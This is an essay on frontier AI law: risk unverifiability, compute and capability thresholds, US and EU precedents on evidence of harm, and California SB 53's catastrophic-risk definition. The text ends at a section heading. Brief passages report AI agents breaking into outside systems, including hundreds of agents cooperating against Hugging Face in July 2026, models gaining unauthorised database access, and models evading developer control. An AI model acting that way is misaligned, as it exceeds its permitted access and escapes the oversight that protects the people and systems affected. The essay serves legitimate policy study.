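# How Law Turns Unverifiable AI Risks into Enforceable Duties and Capability Thresholds

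## Why AI risks are hard to prove and what an enforceable law must contain

Frontier AI law governs the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which the industry calls frontier models. The European Union's duties for such models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Eight weeks later, California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed the first American statute on the subject (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

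Frontier AI laws address the risk that a model will cause harm on a very large scale because it helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack unsupervised or escapes its developer's control. Nobody can yet measure how likely such events are, and people disagree about how much evidence a legislature should require before it acts. A court can enforce a duty only if it can tell whom the duty binds, what they had to do and whether they did it. Most of the difficulty in frontier AI law is in turning a suspected harm into such a duty.

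Suppose a developer has trained a model, and some of its staff suspect that it could help a person with no laboratory experience make and release a pathogen. In their tests, volunteers who use the model write better plans than volunteers who have only a search engine, but the groups are small and chance could explain the gap. The model also makes mistakes that an expert would catch but a novice would not. A second team, more skilled at prompting, gets better answers than the first, and nobody knows what a third team would get. A legislator who will never see these tests has to write a rule, years in advance, that tells the company what to do and that a judge with no training in biology can apply.

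A rule such as "No developer shall release a dangerous model" would not work, because a judge would have to decide whether a model is dangerous when the company's own experts disagree. The result would depend on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. If the state had to prove danger, it would lose and the ban would have no effect. Requiring the company to prove safety would mean that it lost, as would nearly every other developer of a capable model.

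A real exercise left similar doubts. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack and found that a language model made little appreciable difference to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same teams would later have converged on a deadlier weapon or found other ways to do massive harm with such models. The exercise also used the models available at the time, and newer ones are far stronger.

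### Four meanings of "unverifiable"

People who call an AI risk unverifiable may mean that the harm has not yet happened, that nobody can estimate its probability, that no feasible experiment could settle the matter, or that the developer knows the answer and outsiders have no proof. These differences matter because a legislature can do a good deal about knowledge that developers withhold, but much less about probabilities that nobody can estimate.

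A harm that has not yet happened has no victims to count and no cause to trace. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into events that have occurred, events that people have only imagined, and events that nobody has imagined. They use an AI-assisted biological weapon as an example of how hard even an imagined event is to describe. Still, law deals with imagined events fairly often. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In the 2024 exercise, they had to estimate losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137, given the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosive. Insurers can produce a figure because the scenario is specific and they know what they have insured nearby.

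Some AI risks also stop being hypothetical. By November 2026, GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should carry out its new law, described documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

AI risks are also hard to prove because their probabilities are unknown. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues point out that drug safety mostly avoids this problem. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and have laboratory tests for it, and trials produce enough cases to estimate how often a given dose causes it. Analysts lack such a record for frontier AI, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is worse than the kind Knight described because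 nobody can even list all the possible events. They borrow the term "radical uncertainty" for this condition.

A little insurance arithmetic shows why this matters to a court. In the simplest model, which Carpenter and colleagues take as their starting point, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many events occur. An underwriter therefore needs to know how often events arrive and how large each loss tends to be:

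expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

If an attack would cost $10 billion and one expert puts its chance at 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If another expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A law against models with an expected loss above $1 million a year would forbid the model on the first estimate and allow it on the second, and a judge would have no record of past attacks to help choose between them. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, repeatedly. They concede that this cannot remove the deeper ambiguity. The exercise would still give officials better-informed judgements, and a court could check that a company had done it far more easily than it could check the resulting number.

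More experiments cannot settle every factual question. In a 1972 essay, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can ask in the language of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. The question has a factual answer, but finding it directly, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about eight billion mice, so nobody will ever run the experiment.

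Rare AI harms raise the same difficulty. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate lies below p, testers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure, or three million trials for a rate of one in a million. A developer can fairly easily give a model three million prompts, but it cannot recruit three million would-be attackers, and it would be wrong to let even one of them complete an attack. Testers therefore use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, but they don't know how well success on a stand-in predicts success at the real task. Knight's uncertainty may shrink as incidents accumulate and give analysts a record to work from, but waiting for that record is unacceptable when a trans-scientific question concerns mass death.

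The remaining meaning of "unverifiable" comes from contract economics. In work by Oliver Hart, John Moore and others since the 1980s, a fact is "observable but not verifiable" when the parties to a contract can see it but cannot prove it to a court. For example, an author and a publisher may both know that a manuscript is careless, but a clause that makes payment depend on care will still be hard to enforce. The problem is often worse in frontier AI, because the developer sees the fact and the regulator does not. GovAI also notes that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

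A developer may be unwilling to prove what it knows about its model's risks, because an alarming test result reduces sales. It may also be unable to prove it, if a convincing demonstration would mean publishing instructions for a weapon. A company with good private grounds for thinking its model safe may have just as much trouble conveying them.

The pathogen case involves all four difficulties: the attack has not happened, nobody knows how probable it is, the decisive experiment is unthinkable, and the company holds the most informative test results on its own servers. A statute can address the last difficulty directly by requiring disclosure, punishing false statements and protecting employees who come forward. It cannot force anyone to disclose a probability that nobody knows. But a legislature can make evidence accumulate, which GovAI describes as a purpose of California's law, and in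 the meantime write rules that apply whether or not the probability is known.

### What a rule needs before a court can enforce it

An enforceable rule has five parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a person or a model under the rule. The duty is what that person must do or refrain from doing. The evidence is the record that lets others check whether the person complied. The decision-maker is the official or court with authority to judge that record, and the sanction is what follows from a breach.

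This invented rule has all of them. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must have an outside laboratory run a named test of whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack, and file the laboratory's signed report before releasing the model. If no report is on file, the attorney general may sue, and a court may fine the company up to a million dollars.

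Without a threshold for computing power, every case begins with a dispute over whether the law covers the company. If the law requires "due attention to biological risk" instead of a named test, a company can comply by filing a page declaring that it paid attention. Without a signed report, the attorney general has to reconstruct what happened inside a laboratory months earlier. The law must also say who may sue, because otherwise no one can. Without a fine, a company that is late with its release can skip the test and lose little except some goodwill.

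When the rule has every part in place, a judge only has to check whether a report is on file. That check doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. A company could commission the test, file an alarming report and release the model the next morning without breaking the rule. The legislature could forbid release after a bad result, but it would then have to define a bad result, which brings back much of the original difficulty. Every frontier AI law makes some compromise of this kind between what a court can check and what the legislature is worried about.

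California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly imposes duties that a court can check. The heaviest fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a stated amount of computing and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits the risk of large-scale harms, which the statute calls "catastrophic risk". Evidence of whether a company complies includes the framework, a transparency report with each new model, reports of serious incidents and disclosures by employees whom the Act protects from retaliation. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Only the Attorney General may sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed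 $1 million per violation.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a reasonable defence of the duty the legislature chose, but it doesn't show that a company that keeps the required documents in order is also keeping its models safe.

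Even a carefully drafted statute can impose duties on some developers without setting a penalty for violating them. In California, a developer with revenue below the $500 million line must still publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limit their main penalties in the same way. A smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would be breaking the law, but a prosecutor would have to look for a sanction in another statute.

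For a year, the European Union imposed duties on providers of AI models with systemic risk but could not fine them for breaches. The European Union's *Article 55* page explains systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the providers' duties from 2 August 2025, which included notifying the Commission and assessing and mitigating risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year as one of technical dialogues with providers, and reports that most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice and are implementing it. Some cooperation evidently occurs before penalties apply, although these companies knew when penalties would begin. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand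 access to a model, order it off the market or impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Many of these rules depend on a threshold, a point at which a developer's duties change. Legislators and developers define these thresholds by computing power, capability or risk.

The amount of computation used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The count measures the total work, regardless of speed. California, New York and Illinois all set their line at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). A machine performing a billion billion operations every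 second would reach the EU's line in about four months and the states' line in a little over three years. The three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the line by splitting the work into stages.

One such line is a compute threshold, a trigger set at a number of operations used in training. Legislators use it as a measurable proxy for the danger they care about. It is useful in court because the number is in the developer's records. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

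A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which safeguards or duties apply, such as being able to give a novice enough help to reproduce a known pathogen. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs an evaluation, which is one or more tests meant to show what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations score the model's answers to questions, and others compare people who have the model with people who do not. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester made too little effort. California's statute requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, and does not list any itself.

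A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone treats as acceptable, such as a chance below one in a million a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. This type of threshold is the closest to what a legislator wants to control, but the hardest for a court to apply, because it requires a probability that cannot be established under Knight's uncertainty and Weinberg's trans-science. California's definition of catastrophic risk gives figures for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material".

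The model in the pathogen case could therefore exceed one type of threshold but not another. Its training records might clearly show more than 10²⁶ operations, but its evaluations might leave doubt about whether it meets the capability threshold, and no one could responsibly say whether it exceeds a risk threshold.

As of December 2026 the main frontier AI laws are these:

| Law | Date of effect | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Source |
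|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | California Legislature; Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure filings | New York State Senate |
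| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework; annual independent audit; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure filings | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | European Commission; PubAffairs Bruxelles |

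## How much evidence the law needs before it acts

Someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies a trigger or a duty before drafting one. In the United States, legislatures have the most freedom to act on limited evidence. When a company challenges an ordinary business regulation, federal judges ask only whether legislators could have had a rational basis for it, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that "rational speculation" without any data is enough. California's legislators therefore did not have to prove that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe before they passed their act, though laws that restrict or compel speech can face a stricter test.

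Agencies and courts have less freedom to act on weak evidence. An agency has to show that the facts fit the statute that gives it power, and a judge needs grounds in the trial record to order a company to stop doing something. American judges worked out much of the law on unproven hazards in the 1970s, in disputes over pollutants that might make people ill decades later. They disagreed about how strong the suspicion of harm had to be and which side should lose if the science stayed unsettled.

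### Reserve Mining and Ethyl

The Reserve Mining Company began processing iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, in 1955. By the 1970s it was discharging about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, the source of drinking water for Duluth and other towns. Laboratories could not meaningfully distinguish some of the fibres in the waste from a form of asbestos. Asbestos workers were dying of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but they had breathed heavy doses of dust. Nobody knew how many fibres the people of Silver Bay were breathing, or whether swallowing fibres did any harm. The federal government sued in February 1972, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. After a trial with more than 100 witnesses, a district judge ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which would have closed the plant.

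To address the drinking water question, the trial court commissioned a study comparing tissue from Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years before they died with tissue from Houston. The study found virtually no fibres from Reserve's waste. The plaintiffs' main medical witness had said before the results came in that such a finding would persuade him there was no danger so far, but the plaintiffs later argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. On appeal, Judge Myron Bright (1975), in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, treated the study as good evidence that there was no emergency, but he did not think it cleared the company.

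Bright relied heavily on Arnold Brown, a doctor the trial court had appointed as a neutral expert. Brown testified that as a scientist he could not predict a single case of cancer in Silver Bay, but as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should be removed from the air and water if possible. Bright accepted that harm was not more likely than not, but he found a "reasonable medical concern" and held that this was enough under a federal statute on water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

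But Bright would not close the plant, which employed more than 3,000 people, because the losses from closing it were certain and the illness was not. He gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, a project the company priced at $243 million. The chronology in *Environmental Justice* gives the eventual deadline as 15 April 1980, so his decision allowed about five more years of discharges.

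The other leading case concerned lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Both sides agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food, and some children take it in from old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. Researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically expose volunteers to harmful doses.

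In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976), the manufacturers argued that "endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for five of the nine judges, rejected both readings. He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. He also reasoned that danger does not require a fixed probability of harm, because a small chance of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a small one. This resembles an underwriter's calculation of expected loss, but Wright did not require the EPA to quantify either the probability or the harm.

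He still required the agency to give reasons. It had to make findings when a rule depended on a question of fact. When a rule depended on a judgement about risk at the edge of scientific knowledge, an adequate explanation was enough. Officials could then reason from trends, imperfect data and suspected but unproved relationships, but they could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

A three-judge panel first struck down the lead rule, over Wright's dissent. Bright borrowed from that dissent in *Reserve Mining*, and Wright then cited Bright when the full court reversed the panel. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the *Ethyl* decision, took the narrow vote as a sign that judges still had difficulty reviewing decisions about the future. It probably helped that both remedies were gradual. Bright held that the evidence could not justify closing the plant immediately, and the EPA phased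 in its lead limits over several years.

### Benzene and the burden of proof

Four years later the Supreme Court demanded more evidence under a different statute. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Scientists agreed that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had only one study suggesting any extra risk at or below 10 parts per million. In that study, Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2. However, the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

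OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens. Under that policy, the agency assumed no exposure was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion striking down OSHA's benzene limit, though it lacked a majority. Four justices agreed that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" that a new limit would reduce. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car unsafe. He added that OSHA's reading of the statute would have let it impose enormous costs over any of thousands of suspect substances. Only three justices signed the passage requiring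 OSHA to prove that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour kills one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the benzene risk may have fallen between them. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or at most about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens did not decide whether such a risk would be significant, because OSHA had rejected the estimate and had not offered its own.

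He also left the agency more freedom than people who cite the case sometimes acknowledge. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could use assumptions that erred towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a limit of, say, 5 parts per million and require monitoring and medical tests at lower exposures to learn whether the limit was too high.

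Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Someone has to bear that burden, and Congress can decide who. Stevens pointed out that some statutes require whoever opposes a rule to prove that the substance is safe. OSHA's statute did not, so the agency lost if the evidence was evenly balanced.

### Pfizer and the precautionary principle

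European law starts from the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a serious threat before scientists have established that it is real. Weaker forms of the principle only permit action, while stronger forms require whoever wants to sell a product to prove that it is safe.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to promote growth. Some scientists feared that it would breed resistant bacteria, which could pass to people and make related medicines useless. The Council of the European Union withdrew the drug's authorisation, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, because economic interests could not outweigh public health (*Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). Three years later the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according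 to a summary by the United Nations environment programme (UNEP, 2002).

The judges held that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, according to the case note *Precautionary Principle*. But officials may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", by which the court meant scientifically unverified conjecture. There must be some probability of harm, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The European Commission's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk, but the court let the Council depart from that advice because the Council had given reasons of comparable scientific quality.

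An attack that has never happened is hypothetical in the everyday sense, but *Pfizer* does not rule out action against it if scientific data support the steps by which it could happen. Litigants have since also used the precautionary principle to argue that a European measure protected the public too little, and *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle* examines such cases.

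### A catastrophic AI risk under each standard

No court has applied these four standards to a frontier model, so the conclusions below are judgements about whether an argument would probably succeed or fail. They assume an agency or court is acting under a statute worded like the one in each case.

| Case | What officials must show | On the evidence of 2024 | After the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
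| *Reserve Mining* | Reasonable concern, based on an acceptable but unproved theory | Perhaps enough for a modest duty | Enough |
| *Ethyl* | Significant risk, where severity can offset low probability | Close | Enough |
| *Benzene* | A significant risk, more likely than not, that the rule would reduce | Not enough | Probably enough for cyberattacks; doubtful for biological weapons |
| *Pfizer* | A risk that scientific data support but need not prove | Doubtful | Enough for cyberattacks; probably enough for biological weapons |

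In 2024, the case that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack rested mostly on expert argument, and the RAND exercise had found that a language model made little difference to the planners. A court might have treated that result as Bright treated the Duluth tissue study, only as evidence against an emergency. The AI case was weaker than *Reserve Mining* in one respect, because nobody could point to a group of people killed by an AI-assisted biological attack. Asbestos had already killed workers, and the doubt in *Reserve Mining* was about the dose and the route into the body. But the possible harm from AI was far greater, and under *Ethyl* that lowers the probability an agency has to show. An agency might have been able to defend a duty to run tests. It would have struggled to defend a ban on release, and under *Benzene* it would have lost because it had no finding that the risk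 was significant.

Developers supplied better evidence in 2025, in statements collected in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. A judge would probably take such statements seriously because they are awkward for the companies.

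The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes software exploits and break-ins that have happened since then. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An agency could now cite events as well as forecasts when regulating the risk of cyberattacks. It would still have to show under *Benzene* that its rule would reduce the risk, which is hard when the rule only requires a company to write a plan. The 2026 incidents prove little about biological weapons. They make it more plausible that models can act in ways their developers did not intend, but an agency would still have to infer the rest of its case.

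Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" to mean inferring future risks only from past experience. Any standard that relies heavily on incidents has a version of this problem. Software break-ins are frequent and mostly survivable, so evidence about them builds up, but an engineered pandemic might come without smaller ones first.

Stevens's illustrations also fit catastrophes badly because they describe the risk to one person. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million Americans. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. For each of some 340 million people, the risk of death is about 1 in 3.4 million per year, or 1 in 75,000 over 45 years, far below one in a thousand. An official who looked only at individual odds might dismiss the risk, although few legislators would dismiss an even smaller chance of a million deaths. Wright's approach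 in *Ethyl* handles this better because he let the size of the harm count directly.

### The science charade

When an agency must find a significant risk before it acts, but science cannot settle the question, it has a strong reason to pass off its own judgement as a scientific result. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this practice the "science charade" in her 1995 article *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*.

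Suppose a very high dose of a chemical gives cancer to a fifth of the rats in an experiment. To set a limit for workers, an agency has to estimate the effect of a dose thousands of times smaller. It will predict some deaths at any exposure if it assumes risk falls in proportion to dose, but it may predict none if it assumes the body clears small amounts harmlessly. The rat data are compatible with both assumptions, so officials have to choose partly by asking which mistake they would rather make. Wagner complained that agencies presented such choices as though they followed from the data alone.

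She put much of the blame on the incentives that courts create. Judges who feel unqualified to second-guess experts tend to defer to an agency on technical matters, while an openly stated policy choice gives challengers something to attack. OSHA's experience fits her account. It lost in court after stating its carcinogen policy openly, then adopted the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. Researchers had produced better studies by then, but the estimates still depended on assumptions about low doses.

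Because of the charade, companies and unions argue for years about dose curves when they really disagree about how cautious to be, and voters don't see that disagreement. An AI agency could easily repeat the charade. Suppose the agency announced that a model becomes dangerous at a certain score on a biology test. If the test results were inconclusive, officials would have chosen that score based on how much risk they were prepared to accept.

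Wright's distinction between findings and reasons would let an agency admit this. The drawback, which worried Stevens, is that an agency that only has to give reasons might be able to regulate almost anything. A legislature has less need to pretend otherwise. California's lawmakers, for example, could pick $500 million in revenue as a dividing line without proving that companies become more dangerous at that point.

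### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter bill, California's governor asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, discusses what an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called the evidence dilemma. Officials who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

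The panel found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, among other things. The dilemma applies to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, for which the panel found growing but still unclear evidence. Experts who read the same evidence disagreed about whether such harms were decades or months away.

Bommasani and colleagues want policy to follow evidence, which they define broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also ask policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to those people already accept from tools such as search engines. Where evidence is thin, they recommend rules that produce more of it, such as disclosure requirements,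 access for outside researchers and incident reporting. California's act, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, follows this approach. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had set out the main objection earlier in 2025, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence should inform policy, but they think that requiring strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect real risks. They also think the existing evidence is a biased sample, because researchers study harms that are easy to measure and have precedents, and companies choose which of their results to publish. If a government will not act without proof and developers hold most of it, they can delay regulation by withholding it.

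Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite precedents for that, recounting how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. That is fair to the companies, but it does not fully answer Casper and his co-authors, because even a developer with good intentions decides which tests to run and how much to say about them.

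The usual reply is that rules written too early entrench mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment warns that AI changes so quickly that a premature response could lock in ineffective policies. For example, earlier gains had come mainly from training. In the months after the 2024 veto, developers made much of their progress by using more computing power when running models, so a rule based only on training would soon have been outdated.

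A precaution can also create a new hazard. After refiners stopped using lead, many turned to MTBE, an additive that reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States, as Thomas McGarity recounts in *MTBE*. The Clean Air Act had a provision for this kind of problem, which required the EPA to consider substitutes before prohibiting an additive outright. Supporters of precaution can also cite this story, because McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or reduced the crisis.

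Delay can entrench mistakes as well. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early technical decisions persist after their dangers become obvious, so a government that waits may find the industry already built around an unsafe design. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how hard it is to undo. A legislature can easily repeal a reporting duty, but it cannot give a company back the year it lost by delaying a useful model, or reverse a pandemic.

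Casper and his co-authors distinguish rules that limit what developers may build or release from rules that make them document, test and disclose. This removes part of the disagreement, because a demand for more evidence is a reasonable objection to the limits but a poor objection to rules whose purpose is to produce evidence. OSHA's benzene rule similarly required regular monitoring and medical examinations from 0.5 parts per million, half the exposure limit. The industry fought the exposure limit up to the Supreme Court but did not challenge the lower threshold.

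The disagreement over what should happen once the evidence arrives is harder to resolve. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the act's definitions, but legislators are free to ignore them, and a company can report alarming results every year without facing stricter duties. Legislators could commit in advance to stricter rules if certain evidence appeared, but they would have to describe that evidence, and the harm it points to, precisely enough for a judge to recognise both.

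## Defining the harm in words a court can apply

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

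The act uses this definition to set what a large developer's framework must cover, which misleading statements the state can punish, and some of the incidents that developers must report. It does not forbid anyone to create a risk that meets the definition, so a judge will seldom have to decide whether a model was catastrophically dangerous. Disputes will more often be about whether a company ignored or misdescribed a listed danger, but the judge will still need to know what each phrase in the definition means.

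### California's definition, phrase by phrase

In ordinary accident cases, judges usually call a harm "foreseeable" if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. A court can therefore hold a developer liable for dangers that its own researchers have written about, and excuse it for one that nobody had imagined. It is less clear how closely the foreseen harm must match the actual one. When California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its models in July 2026, the Attorney General's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI could surely have foreseen that models being tested on hacking might attack something outside the test. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would cooperate against one particular company.

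The definition uses the word "material" instead of a probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied merger talks, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size. A California court that borrowed this approach would still need some idea of the probability, but it could treat a small chance of mass death as material, much as Judge Wright let severity offset probability in *Ethyl*.

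A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause. In injury cases, California courts similarly require the defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and more than a remote or trivial one. A model that corrected the spelling in an attacker's plan would not meet the "materially contribute" standard. It probably would if it solved a problem the attacker was stuck on. The case is harder to judge if the model saved a capable attacker three weeks.

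The casualty threshold requires at least 51 victims, in California or anywhere else, but the act does not define "serious injury". Its definition of property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Whether lost business counts is unclear. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Part of that cost came from work that airlines and hospitals could not do, which a judge might well decide was not a loss of property.

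The meaning of "single incident" could be worth a great deal of money to a defendant. Larry Silverstein, who leased the World Trade Center, spent years disputing with his insurers whether the attack of 11 September 2001 was one occurrence or two, because his policies paid up to about $3.5 billion for each. The attack counted as one occurrence under some policies and two under others because their wording differed. California's act does not define an incident, so a court would have no definition to consult in deciding whether damage caused by copies of the same model in several cities over a month was a single incident.

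The first listed behaviour is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A court can ask specialists to compare the model's help with their own, but they may struggle to grade a model that gives excellent advice on nine points and ruinous advice on the tenth.

The second behaviour is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes a criminal who uses a model to break into a power grid and directs it at each step. It is unclear whether a supervisor who approves a thousand actions an hour without reading them provides meaningful oversight. The listed crimes also depend on a state of mind, such as the intent to steal, so a judge would have to infer intent from the model's behaviour or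 leave that element out.

The remaining behaviour, evading the control of the developer or user, is the broadest. It requires neither hacking nor deceit. It might even cover a model that complies with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the developer's restrictions), although such a model evades its developer's control by following its user's instructions.

The act then excludes, among other risks, those from information that anybody can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for the broad class of general-purpose models. Because the source can't be a foundation model, two developers can't each excuse themselves by pointing to the other's chatbot. Most disputes would be about whether the other source's form is similar enough. A university library may hold every fact an attacker needs, but a model that picks out the right paragraphs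 and corrects the reader's mistakes provides help that the library does not.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so state courts do not have to judge how the military uses a model. The act does not specify whether this exclusion covers contractors. Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing to it. This seems redundant, since the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products. Judges must, under the act, read any unclear phrase liberally to achieve the act's purposes.

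### The same harm in New York and Brussels

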